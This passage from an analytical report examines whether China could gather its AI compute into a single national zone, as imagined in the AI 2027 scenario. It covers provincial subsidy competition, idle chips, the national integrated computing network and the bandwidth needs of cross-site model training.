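In the scenario, the government avoids most of this damage by sending new chips to the zone and leaving old ones where they are. But the new chips also have buyers. Guo Jin writes that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run close to full capacity and that customers have already booked the capacity these centres plan to add. Beijing could break those contracts, but it would then have to explain to several hundred million users, and to every ministry responsible for spreading AI through the economy, why their services had stopped improving.

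### Why provinces compete

The Party leadership in Beijing decides a provincial leader's next job. According to American Affairs, local officials advance by producing visible achievements during their own term in sectors that Beijing calls strategic. A computing centre suits this purpose because an official who approves one has a good chance of opening it while still in office. Centres usually take two or three years to build, and Guo Jin mentions one in the city of Wuhu that took nine months.

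Central funding adds to the pressure. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan, but provinces usually have to contribute their own money to get a share, and they then need results to justify the spending.

Local governments then compete by offering the land, power and subsidies they control. Guizhou has no frontier AI company, but the power bureau in its Gui'an New Area development zone built five substations and 130 dedicated lines for datacentres. It is adding another four-gigawatt substation, with as much capacity as the whole fictional zone draws in August 2027.

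Cities with AI companies try to keep them by paying part of their computing bills. They usually do this with compute vouchers, which cover 30 to 60% of what a company pays to rent chips. The NDRC encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and cities began to outbid each other. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, has offered up to $1.1 million. Shenzhen pays up to 60% for start-ups, and Shanghai pays 80% of some training costs. Beijing's city government refunds 40% for Chinese chips and 30% for foreign ones, to support Chinese chipmakers as well.

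Provincial governments also invest directly. Lin counts more than thirty, each with its own capital and favourite firms, some of which are based in other provinces. Each government hopes to claim credit for the next DeepSeek. He notes that officials in Anhui gave regional competition as the reason for their investments in the province's AI plan, not national security or Beijing's strategy.

When a data centre fails, the loss usually falls on a local state company, which can hope for a bailout. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, and it gives the company little reason to stop spending. According to official figures cited by The Korea Times, local governments' hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan to 6.5 trillion in the two years to the end of 2025. Much of the decline came from Beijing replacing these debts with official local bonds, which local governments still have to repay.

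Chenggang Xu, an economist now at Stanford, has the best-known theory of this arrangement. In *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011), he called China a regionally decentralized authoritarian regime. Political power is centralized in the Party leadership, which appoints and dismisses provincial leaders, but those leaders run most of the economy and have wide freedom in how they carry out national policy.

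In earlier work with Yingyi Qian, Xu compared China with the Soviet Union. A Soviet ministry ran one industry across the whole country, so factories depended on suppliers in distant regions. Chinese provinces were more self-contained, each with a range of industries. Beijing could therefore compare their results and promote the winners, and a failed experiment in one province did not stop the others. The same structure encourages duplication, because if Beijing rewards success in AI, even provinces with no particular strength in it will build computing centres.

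Beijing is still powerful. Officials who compete for promotion by building centres would presumably compete just as hard to deliver chips to Tianwan if the Party began to reward that. Xu and Di Guo make a similar point in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026). They write that the Party commands even private firms and can mobilize enormous resources for a single feat, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, but they doubt that it can sustain the long series of innovations that an industrial revolution needs. A giant site at Tianwan would be much closer to a single feat than to such a series. Guo and Xu also count DeepSeek as a product of mobilization, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's account that it began as a hedge fund's side project and at first avoided both outside capital and state money.

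Political scientists have a different explanation for why Chinese policies are piecemeal. The idea of fragmented authoritarianism grew out of Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy decisions in *Policy Making in China* (1988). Below the top leaders, authority is divided among ministries, provinces and large state companies. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. Big projects advance by bargaining, with each participant wanting something in return for its consent, and disputes the participants can't settle go to the top leaders.

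A compute zone would need the planning agency's approval, the grid company's power lines, the host province's land, Huawei's chips and the consent of the cloud companies' many partners. Any of these parties could ordinarily delay it. But in AI 2027 the General Secretary starts the zone himself, and a leader's personal attention breaks such deadlocks. Lieberthal and Oksenberg's idea also fits economic policy better than the army or the security services, so a zone under military protection might avoid much of the bargaining. Fragmentation is more likely to affect what happens after the order. Provinces could rename their own centres as branches of the national project, and companies could hand over their worst chips first.

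A recent case shows companies' local ties and Beijing's power over them. In November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. Chen, a Politburo member, had a reputation for supporting technology companies. On the next trading day, shares in two AI chip designers, Shanghai Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, fell by 24.7% and 18.5%. The authorities named no companies in the notice, and the asset manager KraneShares also blamed a wider fall in Asian AI stocks. Still, some investors evidently thought these companies' prospects depended partly on one local leader, whom Beijing could remove at any time.

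### Hohhot, Jiujiang and Xinjiang

Three places that are trying to attract much the same business show how this works in practice. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has about 125 EFLOPS of computing capacity, almost all of it for AI. According to an article by Lian Peng (2026) on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics, the city sets aside 128 million yuan a year for the industry, including 50 million for compute vouchers, 25 million for data projects and 20 million for vouchers to use AI models, and has set up a 3 billion yuan investment fund. Its officials used to promote it as China's "cloud valley" and now want it to be the world's "computing valley".

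Jiujiang is an industrial city on the Yangtze in Jiangxi province, much closer to the customers on the coast. According to Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026), it subsidises computing and electricity bills. Its 2 billion yuan industrial fund has already paid out more than half its money, mainly for power and computing facilities. The city is also lobbying for lower electricity prices and for permission to connect datacentres directly to wind and solar plants.

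Xinjiang, in the far north-west, wants to turn from an energy province into a computing province, and hopes to take over model training from companies in the east. Remina (2026) lists its attractions as a cool, dry climate, plenty of wind and sun, and a position from which it could back up the national network.

All three present themselves as part of a national plan. Hohhot and Xinjiang cite East Data, West Computing, and Jiujiang was among the first cities in a national pilot for computing with very short delays. So Beijing's attempt to divide the work among regions has given each of them an official reason to bid for it. Hohhot also faces competition within Inner Mongolia from neighboring Ulanqab, which is larger, with 190 EFLOPS of computing capacity in August 2026.

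The articles on these places are close to advertising, and the sums in them are small. Hohhot's 128 million yuan is about $19 million. If its vouchers pay for half of each bill, they support about 100 million yuan of rentals a year, far too little to create a rival to DeepCent. But the subsidies help fill buildings, and each building has an owner, a lender and a local official who need chips to keep arriving. If 80 or 90% of new chips went to the coast of Jiangsu, where Tianwan is, many of these owners would have empty halls and loans to repay.

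### What Xi has said about the waste

In March 2024 Xi told delegates to the annual session of parliament that local governments should not all rush into the same new industries. He made his best-known complaint at the Central Urban Work Conference on 14 and 15 July 2025 (described in Agarwal, 2025, *Why is Xi Jinping unhappy with Chinese officials over AI, EV investments?*). He said the same projects kept coming up, naming AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

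Xi also attacked "three pats" officials, who pat their heads as they make a rash decision, pat their chests as they promise that all will be well, then pat the dust off their trousers and leave. Saxena relays these remarks from the Financial Times in *China's Xi Issues Rare Warning on Over-Investment in EVs, AI*, and adds that the rush to build had already left processors unused in new datacentres. Consistent with this, Guo Jin's figures show that AI computing centres used on average only 30% of their chips' capacity in 2025.

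Xi returned to the subject at the Central Economic Work Conference that December. Xinhua's *To Promote High-Quality Development, the General Secretary Stresses Local Conditions* (2026) quotes him asking why regions all choose the same work when they differ as people do, some old and some young. In January 2026 he warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI, but in the same speech he called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove technical bottlenecks. According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026), the authorities had by then begun to sell surplus computing capacity.

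Xi visited Ulanqab on 16 October 2026 and, according to the South China Morning Post, warned against blind competition and against development that ignores local conditions. The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), does not include this warning and says he told officials to run finished projects efficiently and complete the next ones on schedule. Xinhua's Chinese commentary does report his call for regions to build on their own strengths, and it cites Ulanqab, with its cheap wind power and cool air, as a good example. The visit was therefore at least as much an endorsement as a rebuke.

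Xi's warnings are good evidence that he sees a problem, but weaker evidence that he can fix it. China's AI compute nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, mostly after his question in July 2025. Much of that growth came from companies rather than the local governments he was criticizing, so it doesn't show that those governments ignored him. But he probably wouldn't have repeated the point so often if they had all listened.

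As a remedy, he wants Shanghai to nurture companies that build models and Ulanqab to supply computing run on clean power, while many other places do something else. That would leave fewer computing centres in fewer provinces, but it would not create a single national zone.

On 25 November 2026 *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, took up Xi's remarks in blunter terms. It said many local governments had hurried to secure land and resources as an "entry ticket" to the industry and had bought chips without asking who would use them. etnet's *Study Times: Computing Supply Must Avoid a “Headlong Rush”* (2026) summarizes the argument. Local state companies bought low-end and mid-range chips that could not keep up with larger models, and adapting software to them was difficult and expensive. The newspaper said the difficulty lay in putting computing centres to use rather than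 in building them. Centres that find no customers cannot recover their costs, which could put local finances at risk.

The article called for markets to play the decisive part in allocating resources and for the government to prevent another stampede. It doesn't carry the authority of a Politburo decision, but the Party School trains the country's senior officials, and its newspaper would be unlikely to argue for market allocation if the leadership were preparing those officials to send nearly every new chip to a single place.

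### Empty racks and scarce chips

*Study Times* also reported that 71.4% of the country's server cabinets, or racks, were occupied at the end of June. The industry ministry had published that figure in July, and it covers computing facilities in general, not only those for AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, found that occupancy was above 75% in only seven provinces.

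Rack occupancy measures how much space is filled, so a full rack can still hold idle chips. The utilization rate measures how much the chips are used, and Guo Jin puts it at 36.8% for AI compute. Empty racks have no chips to lend. Guo Jin exaggerates the difference with North America by comparing his utilization figure with a vacancy rate of about 1% in datacentres there. Vacancy refers to space, so the proper comparison is with the 28.6% of Chinese racks that are empty, which is still a very large gap.

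China is short of good AI chips. Estimated demand for advanced AI compute in 2026 is about 2,577 EFLOPS, 18% more than the country's entire supply in June. The true shortage must be worse, because that supply includes chips that are not advanced.

Some of the empty space is in older datacentres, which were built for ordinary servers that draw little power. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that these datacentres are often physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert. Empty space where Ascend chips would overheat cannot help relieve a shortage of them.

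The make of chip matters even more. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while many centres with chips from smaller makers stand idle. Most AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another chip takes time and skilled engineers. Huawei offers enough tools and support to make the move worthwhile, but the smaller chipmakers often don't. Demand for some high-end chips is so strong that they still sell for 70% of their original price after five years.

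Size and management also affect how much of a centre's capacity is used. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more have filled over 70% of their racks, mostly through long contracts, but their servers run at only 25 to 40% of capacity. The best centres with about a thousand chips reach 60 to 85%, while most state-owned and western centres of that size run at 25 to 45%. Centres with fewer than 500 chips mostly lose money in price wars. Guo Jin complains that many local governments still behave like property developers, who put up a building and wait for tenants, although AI customers now want help getting their work done.

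Finally, much of the capacity is far from its users. The ministry's regional figures and the market estimates of demand that Guo Jin cites differ most in the west.

| Region | Share of AI compute, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

Data from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while the most demanding uses, such as self-driving cars, need answers within a few milliseconds. Training can tolerate such delays much better. Many western centres prepared for training, but demand shifted towards running models for customers.

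This pattern weakens the claim that a national project could use the computing capacity that provinces waste. The planners at Tianwan would want Nvidia and Ascend chips, which companies are already using. Most of the idle chips are ones that DeepCent's engineers would rather avoid because of their make or age. Guo Jin also notes that chips from different makers lose much of their efficiency when they work together, so moving the idle chips to one site would not make a good cluster. Closing bad centres would save money and electricity, and it might free future orders for better uses, but it would yield few advanced chips right away.

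### Waste as a reason for central control

Duplication might well lead the government to take charge of computing, and Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, has been moving in that direction. On a tour of computing sites in May 2026, he called for stronger planning from the top and the integration of dispersed resources, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). But he also called for a market-oriented approach and a network that connects existing centres. At the end of 2025, during the network's trial phase, its operators could schedule about 7% of the country's AI compute.

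Guo Jin would go further and have the government turn computing centres into proper businesses, as it did with the electricity grid and the railways, and encourage them to grow by combining hardware, software and services. Both industries ended up with very large state companies, though neither put all its equipment in one place.

Beijing has forced a scattered industry to consolidate before. Provinces and small private mines had long competed to dig up rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In May 2011 the State Council called for a few large groups to take over the industry. It took until the end of 2016 for six groups to absorb most of the licensed producers. In December 2021, Beijing combined the rare-earth businesses of two central state companies and the city of Ganzhou into China Rare Earth Group. The largest producer, Northern Rare Earth, stayed outside. Its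 parent belongs to the Inner Mongolian government.

The first stage of the rare earth consolidation took more than five years and the big merger more than ten, whereas the Chinese laboratories in AI 2027 merge in about one. Beijing also set the production quotas for rare earths, so it could easily press companies to merge by refusing quotas to any outside the approved groups. But it might have moved faster if it had believed it was losing a race that would be over in two years.

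Beijing's record in other industries is less encouraging. Lin says that it has spent years trying to reduce overcapacity in batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles, with limited success. Since 2025 it has also campaigned against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that everyone ends up worse off. In AI this includes price wars. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and its rivals followed within days. The campaign would still leave companies competing, but on quality instead of price.

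Chinese leaders also have reasons to put up with some waste. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, writes that Beijing usually announces what it wants, local governments and private investors pay for many attempts, and a few succeed. Huang Ping, a policy scholar in Shenzhen whose essay appears in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, thinks China is better at improving and selling technology than at inventing it, so he wants local governments to have more room for their "entrepreneurial spirit". The companies that survived this competition, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are the ones that planners of a national project would most want to take over.

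Singer doubted that the method would work for AI, because venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in early 2025 and indebted local governments could not make up the difference. Since then DeepSeek and Moonshot have raised billions of dollars, so money is less of a problem for the leading laboratories than he expected. Weaker firms and poorer provinces may still need help from Beijing, which could demand control in return.

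Centralization could also begin with control over chips. The government already keeps companies from buying some American chips, as Lin notes, and it might also decide who gets Huawei's best ones, much as it once rationed the right to produce rare earths. Such a quota could take effect within months. Every existing centre would keep its owner and its old servers, and the chips could still go to a dozen different cities.

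## The case for a national network of many sites

The Chinese government plans to concentrate new computing centres in eight regions, connect them with fast fibre and let customers anywhere rent capacity in any of them. Officials call this the national integrated computing network, and the published plans don't describe a single national site. The network could ease the computing shortage that leads China to centralize in the AI 2027 scenario, without sending chips to Tianwan. But the government would also know where the country's chips are and have a way to send work to them, so it might one day use the network for a single project.

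### East Data, West Computing

The network grew out of East Data, West Computing, a programme the government launched in February 2022. The government has since set up eight national hubs and ten clusters across fourteen provinces, regions and cities. These figures come from an October 2026 essay by Liu Yunjie, a network engineer, in the Party journal *Qiushi*, which appears in English in Ginger River Review, a newsletter on China. A hub is a whole region the government has picked for datacentres, and a cluster is a smaller district inside it. Three hubs surround the rich coastal economies of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. One covers Chengdu and Chongqing, and the other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

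New datacentres are expensive in the east, where most customers are, while the west has plenty of land and energy. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) compares the programme to a power grid. The network carries data, which companies send across the country to wherever wind and hydropower are cheap.

Whether a computing task can move to western China depends on how much delay it can tolerate. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, uses a motorway analogy in an interview with Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*. He says remote surgery needs the emergency lane, but training a large model or rendering a film can wait in line. Training is also the main work DeepCent does in the zone, so Chinese planners already treat it as easy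 to move.

The programme has been better at gathering datacentres into hubs than at moving them west. By the end of March 2026 the eight hubs had more than 80% of China's AI compute, according to Wang and Wu. Yet 55.9% of AI compute was still in the east in June, according to the ministry's regional figures. Some of the hubs are in the east, and new datacentres there count as successes too. Companies like to stay close to their customers. Langfang, about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 datacentres. They serve companies including Huawei and the online retailer JD.com, and handle work for the capital that needs an immediate response.

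Electricity use is a better guide to how much work the hubs do than official capacity, since an idle chip counts fully towards capacity but draws much less power than a busy one. *Mainland Computing Network Grows 39% a Year on Average* (United Daily News, 2026) reports National Energy Administration figures showing that consumption at the eight hubs grew by about 39.5% a year over three years, which would make it 2.7 times as high. In the Inner Mongolia hub it grew by 66.5% a year, to 4.6 times its starting level, compared with 33.3% a year around Beijing. So the west, or at least Inner Mongolia, is doing more computing as well as adding buildings. However, Liu Yunjie complains that China makes too little use of its western capacity and that data links between east and west are too weak.

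Over the four years of this programme, Beijing has shown that it can steer construction towards favoured regions. It hasn't tried to fill a single site within months, so the programme isn't evidence that it could.

### The plans of 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) commits the government to continuing East Data, West Computing and building the national network. Under the plan, officials are also to study the case for ultra-large AI clusters. This provision is the closest thing to a centralized zone in China's published plans, but it doesn't specify a location, size or user for such a cluster.

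In April 2026, China's leadership made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). By June, the country had completed more than 70 high-capacity data links between the computing hubs and other key regions.

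Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's tour of computing sites in May showed how many owners the network would have to bring together. According to the Hong Kong outlet etnet, his stops included a public AI computing centre in Beijing, a platform in Inner Mongolia that schedules capacity across several clouds, and datacentres run by China Unicom and China Mobile. He also visited a zero-carbon computing base in Ulanqab and a site in Hohhot named after Hefei, a city more than one province away. Xinhua reported that Ding wanted better protection for facilities, models, data and networks. In AI 2027, the same worry leads to one guarded site, but Ding asked for stronger security at existing sites.

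On 9 June, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on datacentres across the country. The aim was to join scattered datacentres into one network by 2028. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected Chinese suppliers such as Huawei to provide at least 80% of the technology, including the chips, but said that the NDRC and other agencies were still drafting the plan and that details could change.

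Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the same figure in January 2025, when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure. Bloomberg mainly added details about operators, finance and chips. Together, the two reports suggest that Beijing has worked steadily on the network for some time, which makes a sudden switch to another design somewhat less likely.

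A telecom plan from China's industry ministry targets 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. At about a thousand H100s per EFLOPS, that is roughly 9.8 million H100-equivalents. In AI 2027, China passes 8 million in August 2027. But the target looks cautious given China's recent growth. United Daily News reports that China had 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. At that rate, it would pass 9,800 in early 2028.

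The expected use of this capacity differs more from the scenario than its size does. 24 Chasa (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper, reports that an official at a research centre under the industry ministry forecasts a similar total for 2030 and expects inference to use 85% of it. That would leave about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for training and everything else. The fictional zone has more than three times that amount in August 2027, and DeepCent uses it mainly for research.

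On 9 October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth that comes from technology and higher productivity. The full text, published by Xinhua, mentions the computing network in only one clause, next to a national blockchain network in a paragraph on the digital economy, although some coverage made the computing network sound like a main subject. The guidelines use the term "whole-nation system" for breakthroughs in core technologies and manufacturing supply chains, but not for computing centres.

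A supporter of the zone could still cite the guidelines, which tell officials to treat the whole country as a single chessboard under the Party's central leadership and to choose better locations for major productive capacity. But officials must also respect local conditions, and the leadership threatens to punish those who cause heavy losses by following the crowd or investing blindly. That threat would discourage a province from building another empty datacentre, but it might also make officials nervous about backing a gigantic site for chips that don't exist yet.

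Later in October the Party's commission for cybersecurity and informatization published its own five-year plan, again calling for faster work on the network. In Yesky's *National Informatization Plan for the 15th Five-Year Period Issued*, Dong Yu of Tsinghua University saw a change of emphasis from scattered technical projects to a strategic integration of computing, systems, models and applications. Such integration would not require companies to merge, but it would give the state more say over how their work fits together.

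The most detailed instructions came in November, when the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the NDRC issued a roadmap for communications up to 2030. According to Global Times, they want:

- "orderly development" of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerator cards (the circuit boards that carry AI chips);
- links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second between computing hubs and areas of high demand, and trials of links twice as fast as the latter;
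- large hubs, smaller regional centres and "edge" sites close to users;
- one national platform to monitor and schedule computing capacity.

The large clusters would suit a national training project. Most of the other items would be of little use to a zone that had cut its outside connections.

### Who would own, run and pay for the sites

Under the plan Bloomberg describes, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the new datacentres and make sure they were connected. The money would come mainly from government debt, including special bonds with terms of more than ten years, and from state investment funds. Banks and private investors would also contribute. The total cost, including the power grid, could reach 5 trillion yuan.

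The 2 trillion yuan does not cover what Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies spend on their own datacentres. That may partly explain why the NDRC has cited an estimate of twice that amount for investment in computing networks. Private spending is large by comparison. The 89 datacentre projects in Ulanqab alone represent more than 500 billion yuan of investment, according to Lianhe Zaobao, and many belong to private technology companies.

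Trivium China calculates that the state's share is about $60 billion a year and compares it with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies are set to invest in 2026. Chinese datacentres cost less to build, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. Still, this budget would not be enough for Beijing to outspend OpenBrain's real counterparts, and most of it would go to telecom operators that have no leading AI laboratory.

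The network also relies on exchanges, called "nodes", that connect buyers and sellers of computing. Despite the name, most are not large computing sites. Under the industry ministry's construction plan for the nodes, one national node works with regional nodes and with others for particular industries. Each is meant to register computing capacity, help customers find it and monitor how it runs.

Provincial authorities apply to host a regional node. According to etnet, the builder must be able to fund construction but needs only 50 million yuan (about $7 million) in registered capital, and the operator usually needs a telecom licence. A company with 50 million yuan could run a marketplace for computing but could not buy many AI chips. By September the ministry had approved 17 regional nodes.

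### What scheduling means

A computing centre that joins such a network registers its capacity and receives an identifier, much as a hotel lists its rooms on a booking site. The platform records which chips the centre has and whether they are available. A customer then submits a job with a deadline, a budget and any special requirements. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told Wang and Wu that urgency, budget and chip type determine where a job should run. The customer's data is sent to the chosen centre, and the customer pays.

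China Mobile already runs a network of many sites in the central province of Hubei, combining the 27 city datacentres it has built with other owners' idle capacity. Data takes about one millisecond to cross a city, five to cross the province and ten to get from Wuhan to the national hubs. In Jingzhou, a hospital radiologist uploads CT scans and gets a preliminary AI assessment in under ten seconds. Nationwide, the China computing power platform lists more than 2,000 computing products and over 300 large models, Xinhua reports.

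Scheduling is therefore a form of renting, in which the owner offers capacity, keeps the chips and earns money from each job. If the state commandeered the chips, it would decide who used them even when the owner wanted them for something else. The industry ministry's action plan for interconnecting computing power describes a process that the market leads and the government promotes. The ministry wants "public" computing power throughout the country to have standard connections by 2028. "Public" appears to mean capacity offered to outside customers, which would exclude the chips that a company keeps for its own models.

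Fang Lei, chairman of DataCanvas, which rents out AI computing, explains why owners and customers might want such a market. He says that, apart from companies that develop foundation models, hardly any customer uses more than 20% of its chips' capacity on a single application, so customers pay for computing they don't use. In an interview with China Securities Journal, he proposed charging for computing as utilities charge for electricity, with one unit equal to an hour of computing at 312 trillion calculations a second. Fang sells this service, but his figure fits the low rates of use that Guo Jin reports for many computing centres.

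Official statistics cover several kinds of participation in the network, and it's easy to mistake one for another.

| What the figure covers | Date | AI compute (EFLOPS) | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that a national trial platform could schedule | End of 2025 | 110 | 7% |
| Capacity that a test platform in Shenzhen monitored | About June 2026 | 1,370 | 72% |
| Capacity pooled on the national computing internet platform | End of September 2026 | 362 | 14% |
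| Compute working for the DeepCent group in AI 2027 | Mid-2026 | About 1,500 (converted) | Almost 50% |

The National Data Administration gives the schedulable total as 110,000 PFLOPS (110 EFLOPS). The whole country had 1.59 million PFLOPS at the time. According to Global Times, the trial platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities and made the schedulable part available for business, major research projects and government services. On the same rough conversion as before, that part equals about 110,000 H100s, compared with the DeepCent group's 1.5 million.

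The network's monitoring has advanced much further than its scheduling. Engineers at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, can see the capacity, location and workload of nearly three-quarters of China's AI compute. But this does not allow officials to stop the jobs running on a company's chips, such as Alibaba's.

Even the jump from 7% to 14% may not be real growth, because the figures come from different platforms, whose operators may define "pooled" and "schedulable" differently. The draft *Plan for a New Energy Computing Hub in Chongqing, 2025–2027* proposes that the city alone schedule 110,000 PFLOPS by 2027, partly by bringing in capacity from Xinjiang. That equals the whole national figure for 2025, which suggests either that scheduling is spreading very fast or that capacity is easy to label as schedulable.

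The more important difference from AI 2027 is who uses the compute. In the scenario, one group of laboratories uses almost half of China's AI compute to pursue a common goal. A real platform could schedule just as much compute but divide it among hospitals, film studios and thousands of small companies, all using the same booking system for their own purposes.

### Zhengzhou and the large clusters

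The Zhengzhou site, in the capital of Henan province, looks more like the beginnings of a central pool. It opened in July 2026 as the "core node" of the national supercomputing internet. Global Times (2026), citing the Securities Times, reports that it can offer customers more than 100,000 cards of AI computing power, which makes it the largest pool on that platform so far. Unlike an ordinary regional exchange, it combines a large stock of chips with a national role in scheduling computing at other sites.

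Reports differ on its size. According to another Chinese report from July, tens of thousands of Chinese-made cards are running at the node, which receives work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The larger number may include cards that are elsewhere or not yet in operation. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at the Henan subsidiary of the supercomputer maker Sugon, says that shifting work between centres and smoothing out peaks has raised use across the network from less than 50% to full load. That would be a remarkable result in a country where AI chips mostly stand idle, and his company has an interest in the project.

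Zhengzhou has far less computing power than the zone in AI 2027. In that scenario, a Huawei Ascend 910C counts as 0.4 of an H100. If every card in Zhengzhou were that good, 100,000 of them would equal 40,000 H100s, or 2% of what the zone holds in February 2027. Zhengzhou also sells computing to outside customers rather than serving a single favoured user, and it does so over a network connection that the zone's guards would want to cut.

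According to 24 Chasa, the number of Chinese clusters with at least 10,000 cards rose from 42 at the end of 2025 to 52 by the end of September 2026. This increase shows that several owners are still building big clusters in parallel. A Chinese zone with 80% of new chips would have left very little for ten more clusters of this size. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal 4,000 H100s, so the zone of February 2027 is as large as 500 of them. Some of the 52 are certainly far above the minimum, though, and the figures don't include how compute is divided among them.

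### Liu Yunjie's case for pooling

Liu Yunjie's essay in *Qiushi* starts from some of the same premises as AI 2027. Liu is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research institute in Nanjing. He writes that computing power is a matter of national security, and that a country that can't supply it efficiently will hold back its AI industry and even its defence. China is behind in advanced chips and faces a foreign blockade, so it cannot copy the Western approach of buying ever better chips.

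In the scenario, such a shortage leads Beijing to gather its chips in one place. Liu Yunjie would leave them where they are and connect them with what he calls high-speed rail for computing power. When one site lacked capacity, the network would combine capacity from others, which he describes as winning through numbers. The country's resources would eventually work like "one immense supercomputer", in Ginger River Review's translation.

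Liu Yunjie considers the ordinary internet too unreliable for that, because it sends data in small packets without guaranteeing their delivery. He cites experiments on traditional networks in which losing more than 0.5% of packets halved the efficiency of transmission, and losing more than 1% brought it close to zero. China would therefore need dedicated networks that deliver data reliably and on time. He also reports that, in tests, training models across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was nearly as efficient as training on one site. If that held for the largest models, it would remove a major technical reason for the zone.

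Liu Yunjie has spent his career on networks, and his institute would probably benefit if the government accepted his proposal. An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, shows that the idea is respectable but doesn't make it policy. The issue came out on 16 October, the day Xi warned against blind competition during a visit to Ulanqab. A network that makes scattered centres more useful fits that message well, since local governments could keep the centres they have built.

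Liu Yunjie's proposal would do little to relieve a shortage of good chips. Better links between sites can bring idle capacity into use, which would help companies with modest needs. But few of the idle chips are Nvidia's or Huawei's, so pooling them would be much less useful to a laboratory that wants to train the next leading model.

### A substitute for the zone, or a step towards it

There are good reasons to treat the network as an alternative to the zone. China is building long-distance fibre, regional exchanges and datacentres for many kinds of customer, and a sealed site at Tianwan would need almost none of these. The officials in charge want small companies, hospitals, transport systems and city governments to use more AI. A zone that took nearly all new chips would undermine this policy within a year. It would also leave the telecom operators with expensive fibre links between centres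 that no longer got new equipment.

The network could also serve as preparation for central control, whatever its builders intend now. To direct compute to one project, the government would need to know where the chips are, what type they are and how busy they are. Pengcheng Laboratory can already see this for most of the country. Common standards would make it easier to move jobs between centres with different chips, which DeepCent's engineers also have trouble doing in the scenario. State companies would run most of the new datacentres and would probably obey an order more readily than Alibaba would.

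The first step could be as small as changing what Zhang Xianghong's emergency lane is used for. The lane is currently for tasks that can't wait, like remote surgery. If the leadership decided that training a national model was just as urgent, the platform's operators could put that job ahead of everyone else's. This would be a mild form of commandeering, but it could look like a technical adjustment to outsiders because owners would still have their chips and might still be paid.

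But companies list only their spare capacity on the network, and a national project would need the chips they can't spare. Bloomberg's sources described the plan to link scattered datacentres by 2028, but it was unclear how private companies' own centres would fit in. If those centres stay outside the network, an official could take over every listed chip and still miss most of the hardware that China's best models depend on.

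Beijing could also exert much central control without the platform. A few cloud companies have a large share of the good chips, and the government could give each of them orders directly, as AI 2027 assumes. The network would be most useful for pooling capacity from hundreds of smaller centres, whose chips matter least to a frontier project. It would matter much more if the government required the big cloud companies to connect the clusters they use to train their own models, and then reserved part of that capacity for a laboratory of its choice.

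## Whether frontier training needs a single site

If Beijing reserved part of several companies' clusters for one laboratory, the laboratory's chips would be in several cities. This would matter more for training a model than for answering users' questions, because chips that train the same model have to exchange results constantly, while chips in Gansu and Shanghai can answer questions independently.

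### Why chips wait for each other

A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers spread it over many. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and work out how to adjust every parameter so that the model predicts that text better. These adjustments are called gradients. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet, describes the chips as advancing in lockstep, since none can start the next step until it receives the data it needs from the others. The usual methods assume fast links, identical chips and hardware that rarely fails.

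Developers can divide the work among chips in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the arithmetic of a single layer and exchange partial results many times within each training step.

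Zhou Jun, Sun Yuan and colleagues (2025), in a white paper for Purple Mountain Laboratories on training across regions, estimate that tens of gigabits per second are enough for pipeline parallelism, while data parallelism on about a thousand chips needs hundreds. They keep tensor parallelism inside a single server because it needs responses within microseconds.

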